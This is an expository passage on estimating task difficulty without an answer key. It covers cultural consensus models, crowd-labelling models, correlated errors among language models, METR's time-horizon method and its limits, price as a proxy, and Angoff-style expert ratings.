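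1. Common truth: each question has one correct answer, and it is the same for every respondent.
2. Local independence: once the correct answer is fixed, knowing one respondent's answer tells you nothing more about another's. Respondents may agree often, but only because each of them is more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one.
3. Homogeneity: each respondent is equally reliable on every question, so no question is harder than another.

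In the version they use most, respondent $i$ knows an answer with probability $D_i$, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. If each guess has a 50% chance of being right, someone with a competence of 0.8 is right 90% of the time.

Two respondents both know the answer with probability $D_i D_j$, and then they agree. In every other case at least one of them is tossing a coin, so they agree half the time. If $M_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which they agree, its expected value is

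$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D_i D_j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2M_{ij} - 1 = D_i D_j$$

The quantity $2M_{ij} - 1$ is the agreement corrected for guessing, and anyone can calculate it without an answer key. One pair of respondents gives one equation with two unknowns, which is too few to solve, but three respondents give three equations with three unknowns.

Suppose Ann and Bob agree on 78% of questions, Ann and Cat on 74%, and Bob and Cat on 71%. The corrected values are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Multiplying the two that involve Ann and dividing by the third cancels Bob and Cat:

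$$D_{\text{Ann}}^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64$$

Ann's competence is therefore 0.8. Bob's is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and Cat's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

The competences then determine the weight of each person's answers. The odds that a respondent with competence $D$ is right are $(1 + D)$ to $(1 - D)$, or 9 to 1 for Ann, about 5.7 to 1 for Bob and 4 to 1 for Cat. If Ann answers "true" and the other two answer "false", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "false" are 5.7 × 4 / 9, or about 2.5 to 1. If Ann's competence were 0.95, her odds would be 39 to 1 and her answer would outweigh theirs combined.

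The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, and competences of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 give the same three products. Batchelder and Romney prove that, in general, reversing the entire key and making everyone as reliably wrong as they were previously right fits the answers equally well. They suggest choosing the solution in which most respondents do better than chance. This is usually sensible, but it relies on an assumption about the respondents that no pattern of agreement can test.

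Real agreement rates are also noisy. Over 50 questions, a rate of 78% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and correcting for guessing doubles that error. Researchers therefore prefer to use more than three respondents and look for the set of competences that best fits the agreement rates of all the pairs. Batchelder and Romney simulated groups of ten respondents answering 50 questions. The average estimate was within 0.02 of the true competence in every case, and individual estimates varied only slightly more than they would have with the answer key.

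Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from it, and the method recovered the correct answer to 39 questions. The exception was a false statement that most of the students believed, that the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. With only four students, two good and two poor, the method still recovered 37 answers.

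If the axioms hold, few respondents are needed. Batchelder and Romney calculate that 17 are enough to settle 95% of the questions with 95% confidence when average competence is 0.5, and 6 are enough when it is 0.7.

### A difficulty for each question

As it stands, the model says nothing about difficulty, because the third axiom makes all questions equally hard. Batchelder and Romney propose a way to relax it, and Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014), in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*, use a version that is easier to read. The probability that respondent $i$ knows the answer to question $k$ becomes

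$$D_{ik} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_k)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the respondent's ability, $\delta_k$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Rasch model. This is the Rasch formula applied to knowing the answer, which nobody observes, instead of to answering correctly. With fair guessing, the chance of a correct answer is $D_{ik} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - D_{ik})$, which is the formula for contest problems with the chance of a lucky guess set at one half.

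The 1988 proposal is the same model on a different scale. It multiplies a respondent's odds of knowing an answer by the question's "easiness", $e_k$. Someone with a competence of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so a question with an easiness of one quarter reduces those odds to 1 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction, with $\delta_k = -\log e_k$.

This makes it possible to estimate difficulty without any graded answers, though not for a question on its own. For $N$ respondents and $M$ questions, the 1988 version has $2(N + M)$ unknowns: a competence and a guessing bias for each respondent, and an easiness and a correct answer for each question. Batchelder and Romney require this number to be smaller than the number of answers, $NM$. That is impossible with only one or two questions, however many people respond. Goldbach's conjecture would therefore have to be estimated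 in a batch with other questions, and its difficulty would depend on the batch, since this scale has no natural zero either.

Other versions handle answers other than true or false. *Maximum Likelihood Item Easiness Models for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* covers answers on a continuous scale and tests its models on essay ratings. It offers a multiplicative model of item easiness, which is related to the Rasch model, and an additive one. *The Interval Consensus Model* handles answers given as ranges and estimates how discernible the consensus is on each item. Either approach might suit the forecast for 2050 better than a true/false format.

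Computer scientists arrived at a similar model when they began paying online workers to label images. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, call theirs GLAD. The probability that labeller $i$ gives image $k$ its correct label is

$$P = \sigma(\alpha_i \beta_k)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the labeller's skill, $\beta_k$ is a positive number, and the image's difficulty is $1/\beta_k$. A labeller with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 62% of the time when $\beta = 0.25$. Skill can also be negative, for a labeller who is reliably wrong.

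The multiplication affects how GLAD's difficulties compare with Rasch difficulties. If $b$ is zero in the two-parameter model, the formula becomes $\sigma(a\theta)$, so GLAD's $\beta$ takes the place of discrimination. In GLAD, a difficult image is one on which skill makes little difference. Raising the difficulty pushes everyone's success rate towards 50%, as it does in the consensus model, but the two difficulty scales are not interchangeable.

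In both models, a question that evenly divides the group gets a high difficulty estimate. The group may be divided because the question is too hard for these respondents, because it concerns a coin toss, or because it has no correct answer, as with the two war memorials. The estimate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, although only the first fits what philosophers mean by a demanding task.

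### When the consensus is wrong

Oravecz and colleagues analysed two surveys, and the estimated key matched the real one well for science but poorly for ageing. In the science survey, which had 916 respondents, the estimated key agreed with the scientists' answers on all 12 questions. The estimated difficulties were also plausible. The easiest statement was that the centre of the Earth is very hot, at −2.11, and the hardest was that the universe began with a huge explosion, at 2.15. Someone of average ability had about an 82% chance of knowing the first and a 6% chance of knowing the second.

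The ageing survey had 25 statements and 1,167 respondents. The estimated key differed from the gerontologists' key on 11 statements according to the published table, though the text lists nine. One was that older people are seldom bored. Gerontologists count this as true, but 723 respondents said it was false and only 359 said it was true. By the gerontologists' key, 31% of respondents got it right, which would make it a hard question. The consensus model estimated that the answer was "false" and gave the question a difficulty of −0.25, slightly easier than average.

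Weighting the respondents by competence didn't solve the problem. The model's answer differed from the majority's on three statements, and on two of those the gerontologists agreed with the majority. The respondents with the highest estimated competence were the ones closest to the shared beliefs, some of which were stereotypes. Oravecz and colleagues say they want to find out what a population believes, whether or not it is true, so this doesn't refute them. But the results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the same $\delta$ to measure how hard it is to be right.

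The error can be large. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents give the same wrong answer to a true/false question, and all 100 have average ability, $\theta = 0$. If each of them is right 75% of the time on other questions, the estimated odds in favour of the wrong answer are more than $10^{28}$ to 1. The question then appears to have an 80% success rate. After the correction for guessing, 60% of respondents seem to know the answer, which implies an easy question, with $\delta \approx -0.41$. With the real key, the success rate is 20%, which is worse than guessing, so the best estimate of its difficulty is infinite.

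If the same respondents share wrong answers on many questions, the method misjudges people's competence as well as the answers. For example, suppose that 80 of 100 respondents share a false belief on 20 of 40 questions and know the answers to the other 20, while the remaining 20 respondents know all 40 answers. Measured against the majority's answers, the 80 score 100% and have a competence of 1. The other 20 respondents score 50%, the same as tossing a coin, so their competence is 0. With the real key, these two values would be reversed.

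Factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlations, might catch this. If the axioms hold, a single trait, competence, accounts for all the agreement between respondents, so the analysis should find one factor several times larger than the next. Among Romney and colleagues' students, the first factor was about five times as large as the second. In the imaginary case it would be four times as large, because each camp forms a factor of its own, and an analyst might well accept that ratio. Factor analysis also cannot detect a mistake that everybody makes, because unanimous error and unanimous knowledge produce the same data.

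### The axioms and the four tasks

The axiom of common truth is a safe assumption for the competition problem and the conjecture. In the legal memorandum, it holds only for the part that experts judge by a shared standard. The event being forecast will have a single outcome, but the task asks for a probability, and two good forecasters with different information can reasonably give different probabilities.

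Independence is more doubtful. It is most plausible for the competition problem, where a mistake could lead to any of a large number of wrong answers, although many solvers can make the same tempting mistake. In the other three tasks, respondents share evidence, so they can violate the axiom even if they never talk to each other. Mathematicians who believe Goldbach's conjecture rely on much the same heuristic arguments and on the same computer searches, which have found no counterexample. Forecasters read the same population projections, and lawyers learn from the same textbooks.

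The axiom of homogeneity fails for competition problems because organisers deliberately choose some that are harder than others. Giving each question its own difficulty solves this, but the extended model still assumes that if one person is more likely than another to know one answer, they are more likely to know every answer. That assumption fails for a legal memorandum covering both property and tax, because a property lawyer is more likely to know the answers about property and a tax lawyer the answers about tax.

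The model would rate the conjecture as easy, as happened with the panel of judges. Every mathematician is guessing in the model's sense, but the model cannot represent a well-informed hunch that they all share, so it would attribute their agreement to knowledge.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A developer with an uncheckable question can easily collect answers from a hundred language models, but these provide less evidence than a hundred independent answers would, because the models' mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking independently and at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

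Part of this is probably due to the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. So replacing weak respondents with strong ones, the obvious way to improve a consensus estimate, may make the independence axiom less accurate.

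The cost can be expressed as a loss of respondents. If the errors of $N$ equally good respondents have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average vote is about as informative as that of

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

independent respondents. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. The consensus model would treat them as a hundred, and would report a confidence to match.

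### Three ways to repair the estimate

One remedy is to choose respondents who are likely to make different mistakes. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitable voting rule still converges on the correct answer when voters are correlated, as long as the average covariance between them becomes small as the group grows. Language models would meet this condition if they shared errors only within their own family and new families kept joining the group. But if all the models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, adding more of them would not help. Adding people, or programs that calculate instead of recalling text, seems more promising than adding another language model.

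Another option is to drop the assumption of a single key. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, allow subgroups of respondents to have different sets of consensus answers, and estimate who belongs to which. Applied to the imaginary case, such a model should separate the 80 from the 20 and stop rating the better-informed group as incompetent. But it wouldn't show which group was right, and each question would look easy for both groups because the members of each agree with one another. The model also wouldn't help if everyone shared the mistake, because there would be only one group to find.

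The most useful remedy is to include some questions with known answers. These can establish the respondents' abilities independently of what the majority thinks, and also rule out the reversed key. If ten of the 40 imaginary questions had known answers, and five of those ten concerned the shared false beliefs, the 20 would score ten out of ten and the 80 would score five. The answers of the 20 would then outweigh those of the 80 on everything else. If none of the ten concerned the false beliefs, both groups would have perfect scores and the majority's answers would prevail as before. Known questions therefore help only if people go wrong on them in the same way as on the unknown ones. That is hard to arrange for a question like Goldbach's conjecture, where nobody knows what the shared mistake would be, if there is one.

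### Long answers

All of this assumes that one can tell whether two answers are the same. For multiple-choice questions with $L$ options, the correction for guessing becomes $(LM_{ij} - 1)/(L - 1)$, and the rest works as before. Romney and colleagues treat fill-in-the-blank questions as having a very large $L$. The competition problem is similar. It has a thousand possible answers, so two people who guess uniformly at random would match only once in a thousand attempts on average, which makes agreement much stronger evidence than it is for true/false questions. For answers in general, Batchelder and Romney expect little progress unless someone specifies more about what makes an answer right or wrong.

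Two lawyers' memoranda will differ in wording, so to compare them someone has to break each one into claims, such as "the clause is too broad to enforce" or "the client should renegotiate", and decide which claims mean the same thing. Each lawyer then gets a row in a table showing which claims they accept or reject. Many cells will be empty because a lawyer may have missed a point or thought it irrelevant. Oravecz and colleagues' model allows "don't know" answers and has a separate parameter for how willing each respondent is to guess, but silence in a memorandum is more ambiguous than a "don't know" answer.

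The conversion loses much of what made the task difficult. The list contains only claims that somebody made, so it omits any problem that every lawyer overlooked, even if noticing that problem was the hard part. The claims also depend on each other. A lawyer who picks the wrong statute may get five further claims wrong as a result, and the model will count these as five separate errors. The list also leaves out the order and emphasis of the advice, which matter because an accurate memorandum can still serve a client badly if it buries the important warning on page nine.

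There is also no simple way to calculate the difficulty of the memorandum from the difficulty of its claims, because the result depends on how often errors occur together. If sound advice requires ten claims and a lawyer has a 90% chance of getting each one right, she gets all ten right about 35% of the time when her errors are independent and 90% of the time when they always occur together.

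## Expert time to completion

Expert time to completion is an appealing measure of difficulty for tasks that cannot be graded, because it can be recorded without an answer key. The hours a lawyer spends on a legal memorandum can be counted even if nobody can break the memorandum into claims and compare them with another lawyer's. Unlike fitted difficulty, time also has a natural zero and a unit that everyone understands.

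METR introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon describes a model, but to calculate it METR first has to assign each task a length, which is the measure someone would want for a task whose answer can't be checked.

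### How METR measures the length of a task

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, all of which a program can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples the rules for converting data files to a new format, then write a program that does the conversion. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, with a limit of eight hours.

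For a typical HCAST task the procedure is as follows:

1. METR hires professionals in the relevant field, with about five years' experience on average. They know the field but have never seen the particular project.
2. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, it asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It records their screens to prevent cheating, and it pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.
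3. A program scores each attempt, and METR discards the failures.
4. The task's length is the geometric mean of the remaining times. For two times, this is the square root of their product.
5. Each model attempts the task about eight times, and the program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times are skewed, with a few people taking far longer than the rest. In a later note on the method's limitations, METR estimates that using the ordinary average would increase measured task lengths by about 25%.

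The final step is to fit a curve for each model:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, except that the logarithm of human time replaces fitted difficulty and the slope varies by model instead of by task.

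With natural logarithms, the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. If a model has a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$, its odds on a half-hour task are 4 to 1, an 80% chance of success. On an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a $\beta$ between about 0.77 and 1. Doubling the length of a task therefore cuts a model's odds of success by 41% to 50%.

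One advantage of this method is that $t$ doesn't depend on how any model performs, so even a task that all models fail can have a definite length, such as six hours. The disadvantage is that the formula distinguishes tasks only by length, so it gives a model the same chance of success on any two tasks of equal length.

On METR's tasks, the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. The strongest model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

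### Only successful attempts count

METR's procedure uses a grader both to mark the models' attempts and to decide which human attempts count towards a task's length. The second use is the obstacle for tasks whose answers cannot be graded, because without a grader nobody can tell which human times to keep.

METR discards many attempts. People succeeded on 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks. They succeeded on 286 attempts at the longer tasks, but the paper gives two totals for those. The main text gives 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, for a success rate of 51%. An appendix gives about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, with the same 286 successes, for a rate of 62%. Kwa and colleagues do not reconcile the figures, but RE-Bench probably accounts for most of the difference. METR told people on those tasks to score as highly as they could in eight hours, with no pass mark, so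 their attempts would have added to the total but not to the successes.

METR gives two reasons for discarding failures. First, it could not afford enough attempts to estimate, for every task, how the chance of success grows with time spent. Second, people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme made this worse, since a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by making a quick guess and moving on to another task.

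Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this filter biases task lengths downwards. The people who succeed at a task tend to be the ones who find it easiest, and their times don't measure how long the others would have needed. The bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, so when METR calls something a six-hour task, six hours may be how long it took the minority who succeeded.

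Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for METR's human contractors, counting their failures. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Even so, a model with a two-hour horizon had already passed the contractors as they performed under those conditions.

The filter can make a large difference. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 8 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours and hand in what they have.

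| Rule | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | 4 hours |
| Median, counting each failure as "longer than 8 hours" | 8 hours or more |
| Geometric mean of all four times, without grading | 5.7 hours |

METR's rule gives √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The second rule takes the median of 2, 8, more than 8 and more than 8, which is at least 8 hours. The third takes the fourth root of 2 × 8 × 8 × 8, which is about 5.7 hours. Only the third rule works without a grader. It can also err in the other direction. If the two unsuccessful people had each given up after an hour, the ungraded figure would fall to 2 hours, while METR's would still be 4.

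The second rule is a simple form of survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It is an improvement when the people who failed were just slow. But some of them may have lacked the knowledge to succeed however long they worked, and the rule would wrongly treat them as slow solvers too.

The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The filter therefore matters little for METR's main purpose of measuring a trend, because it changes task lengths for old and new models alike. It matters more for comparing a particular memorandum with a particular programming task. If the memorandum's length accounted for failed attempts and the model's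 horizon did not, a true 50% chance of success would be estimated at 40% to 44%, assuming $\beta = 1$.

### Longer tasks, fewer measured times

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, and it rarely has measured times for them. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on experts' estimates or on how long its staff took when they tested the task. (*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses times that a language model estimated.) So the lengths of the longest tasks are usually estimates, and people can estimate the length of an uncheckable task too.

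Estimates of models' horizons are also least certain at that end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR says it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set of tasks.

METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report on the update from *MIT Technology Review*. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new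 AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's staff could grade the evaluation designs, though doing so would take experts' time. Designing an evaluation is still much more like writing the legal memorandum than a task with an automatic test is. If designing a useful evaluation takes people no longer than programming tasks that the same models complete, then tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty for those models.

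### When is an ungraded task finished?

To record a completion time, someone has to decide when the task is complete. METR's three collections use different methods for this, and none of them applies easily to a task whose answer cannot be checked.

On the single-step fill-in-the-blank tasks, people could keep trying until they answered correctly or chose to skip the task. The recorded time was therefore the time to a correct answer, and measuring that requires an answer key.

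People working on HCAST tasks were given a target score and stopped when they thought they had done enough to reach it. A program then checked whether they had. Without such a check, the time recorded depends on when the worker decides to stop, which varies with the worker and the terms of the job as well as the task. A lawyer on a fixed fee may finish a memorandum in four hours, but spend another five checking it if the client is paying by the hour. METR's contractors also responded to pay when they gave up on tasks early to move on to ones that paid better.

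RE-Bench gives everyone a deadline of eight hours, so METR rates all seven tasks at eight hours, however hard they are. Differences in difficulty can then appear only in the quality of the work. METR therefore sets the pass mark for models at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This approach would fail for a memorandum due on Friday, because no one could measure the quality of its author's work by then.

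Timing could also end when a client accepts the work. This adds a second person's judgement, but it makes the measured time depend on that person. A client who knows little law may accept a first draft that a senior partner would have sent back twice. The same memorandum would then have two completion times, just as a task can have two fitted difficulties when one grader is strict and another is lenient. Lee adds that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

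The wording of a task can matter more than the stopping rule. Anyone can write "true" in answer to Goldbach's conjecture in a second, but mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742, so we know only that a proof takes longer than that. The forecast for 2050 has no obvious end point. A forecaster could spend five minutes or five months on it, and would stop when further work no longer seemed worthwhile.

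METR could partly fix this by using the same rule for both kinds of task. It could calculate the length of its checkable tasks from all submission times, without grading, and compare those lengths with ungraded times for memoranda that professionals wrote on similar terms. An hour would then mean much the same thing for both kinds of task, that a professional worked for an hour before deciding to stop. But this measures the effort people spend on a task, which may be far from the effort it requires.

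### Whose hours?

A task's measured length can depend more on who is timed than on which attempts are counted. Kwa and colleagues found this when they tried their method on work that METR's staff needed done. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from one of METR's software repositories and recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve them. They also gave some of the issues to outside contractors. Three models attempted the issues as well.

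The maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's work, and no automatic test was required. They gave 1 to a solution they could accept as it was, 0.75 if it had minor flaws but was still acceptable, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if someone would have to rework it fundamentally. Different maintainers gave similar scores, with correlations between 88% and 91%. When contractors graded the solutions, the correlations were only 50% to 60%, and they took about 8 minutes per solution, compared with 3.5 for maintainers. So even for ordinary software work, whether a task can be checked with reasonable effort depends on who is available to check it.

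One issue, which Kwa and colleagues split in two, was a pair of unrelated jobs. For four of the resulting six tasks they had times from both groups:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The low end comes from issue 8, where the contractor's solution was not good enough to accept. METR's usual filter would have excluded that attempt, and the remaining contractors took 14 to 19 times as long.

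The contractors were competent but had to learn how the project worked and which tools it used. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and much less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks, but it is METR's reason for treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

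Mixing the two kinds of time could badly distort a prediction. Suppose a job takes a newcomer 80 minutes and an insider 5, and a model has a horizon of 80 minutes based on newcomers' times. With $\beta = 1$, the model's predicted chance of success is 50% using the newcomer's time, but 94% (odds of 16 to 1) using the insider's. A company could make this mistake by asking its regular lawyer how long a memorandum took and then looking up a model's success rate on METR's tasks of that length.

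A similar difference affects the time bands of SWE-bench Verified. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who had no such preparation, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems from the "under 15 minutes" band.

### Work that only people can grade

OpenAI's GDPval uses expert completion times for professional work that has no automatic test. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, completed them and reported how long the work took. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the expert's, without knowing which was which, and judged one better or the two equally good.

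This design makes open-ended work at least partly checkable, but success means something different in GDPval than in METR's tasks. METR's contractors and models had to reach a score METR had fixed, whereas GDPval's standard is one expert's finished work, so a careless expert would make the task look easier for the model. The experts also reported their own times, often for work in a setting they knew well, so these times are more like the maintainers' than the contractors'.

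The experts reported an average of about seven hours per task, but when Liu and colleagues converted fitted difficulty into time, they most often got a few minutes. A lenient judge may explain part of the gap, and a few very long tasks can raise an average. Much professional work, such as formatting a slide deck, also takes a long time without creating many chances to fail.

### Price as a substitute for time

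When nobody has recorded the hours a task took, its price could serve as a substitute. A client and a lawyer normally agree on a fee for a memorandum before the work starts, so a price exists even if nobody ever checks the advice. If prices followed hours and hours followed difficulty, existing fees would provide a scale of difficulty.

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of about 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. METR's note on limitations reports that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate. The note says price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and its author did not know why the correlation was missing.

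The result could mean that price is a poor measure of hours, since clients also pay for urgency and some have larger budgets, or that hours don't reflect difficulty well on these jobs. Timing a few dozen freelancers would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the finding is evidence against using a lawyer's fee to estimate how likely a model is to succeed at the same work.

### Does time measure difficulty or only length?

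One objection is that a long task need not be difficult. Digging a ditch takes all day, and tracing ten million invoices would take years, though each is simple to trace. METR excludes cases like the invoices by counting only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But this rule doesn't exclude a ditch that one person has to dig, or any other long sequence of easy steps that people can't easily split up.

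Length can make a task more difficult even if every step is easy, at least in the sense that people or models are more likely to fail. Suppose a model gets each ten-minute step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a two-hour task, with 12 steps, 54% of the time, and a four-hour task 29% of the time. If nothing else affected its chance of success, time would be an excellent measure of difficulty for that model.

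But then the model would have about the same chance of success on every two-hour task, and in METR's results it doesn't. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So most of these tasks were either easy or very hard for GPT-5, and their length didn't predict which.

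This also affects what a horizon means. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from the chance on a random task of that length. The two chances are equal at 50% but differ at 80%. For example, suppose half the tasks of some length are 2 units easier than average for the model and half are 2 units harder, on the scale inside $\sigma$. If the model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, its chance on a random one is 66%. The second chance is the relevant one for a company with a single memorandum to hand over, because the company knows only the task's length.

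The same tasks also tend to be harder for different models than their length would suggest. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success rate on a task with the rate predicted from the model's time horizon. The differences between the two rates had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, compared with 0.71 for the raw success rates. Human completion time therefore doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for models in general.

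Difficulty also doesn't rise at the same rate along the whole time scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line to results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, though elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that people spend much of a short task reading instructions, which probably adds little difficulty for a language model. METR's staff watched recordings of people on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and saw them spend between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

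A change to a task can even make it longer for people and easier for a model. In one of METR's tasks, the solver has to find a fact in "the AR report", somewhere in a set of folders. Kwa and colleagues made a second version with meaningless file names and no mention of the report's name. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, the file's name contained "ARA", so o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

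Such cases may largely average out when METR estimates time horizons across many tasks. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) judged it relatively unlikely that letting difficulty differ from human time would move its horizons outside their existing confidence intervals. Someone with a single uncheckable task cannot rely on this averaging.

All of these results come from tasks that a program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for its coding agents on real research tasks, which are less tidy, and groups the tasks by how many hours OpenAI estimates a person would need. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success were 50% lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones in March, and 37% lower in October.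 Those reductions are close to the 41% to 50% that METR's earlier results imply for a doubling of length, so time seems to track difficulty about as well on this work as on METR's tasks, at least on average.

Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Some of these jobs probably take longer than others, but at the slopes above, length alone could explain the drop from 79% to 25% only if writing the code took people at least eleven times as long as the monitoring. The hours people need for a legal memorandum would better predict a model's chance of success if the model's record came from other legal work of known length rather than from software.

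## Judgements of difficulty by experts and by models

People can judge how hard a task looks without an answer key or an attempt at the task, so they can judge all four example tasks, including the conjecture and the forecast. A senior lawyer, for example, can say how hard a memorandum looks before anyone starts writing it. Checking whether these judgements are accurate is harder. Most of the evidence comes from examinations, where researchers can compare the difficulty that judges expected with the examinees' results.

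Judges can give one task at a time a difficulty rating, such as 7 out of 10, or compare two tasks and say only which is harder.

### Expert ratings and the Angoff method

Examination boards have long used ratings to set pass marks. In the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, each member of a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for a three-question test are 90%, 60% and 30%, the candidate should get 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 questions right on average. The board averages these totals across the panel to get the pass mark.

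An Angoff estimate is more useful than a rating of 7 out of 10 because it gives the chance that a particular kind of person will succeed at the task. A panel could make the same kind of estimate for the memorandum, for example that a newly qualified lawyer has a 40% chance of giving sound advice. The number would have a clear meaning even though nobody could check it.

Experts vary widely in how well they predict examinees' results. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which the correlation between experts' estimates and examinees' results ranged from about 0 to 0.9. In one study, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while those for the panel's average estimates ranged from 0.80 to 0.87. In another, the panel's correlation stayed below 0.5 although its members had trained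 extensively. Studies of judgements about borderline candidates found correlations from almost zero to 0.80.

Averaging helps less when the judges share errors, as it does with language models. If ten judges each have a correlation of 0.5 with the real difficulties, their average has a correlation of 0.88 when their errors are independent, but only 0.67 when each pair of judges has a correlation of 0.5.

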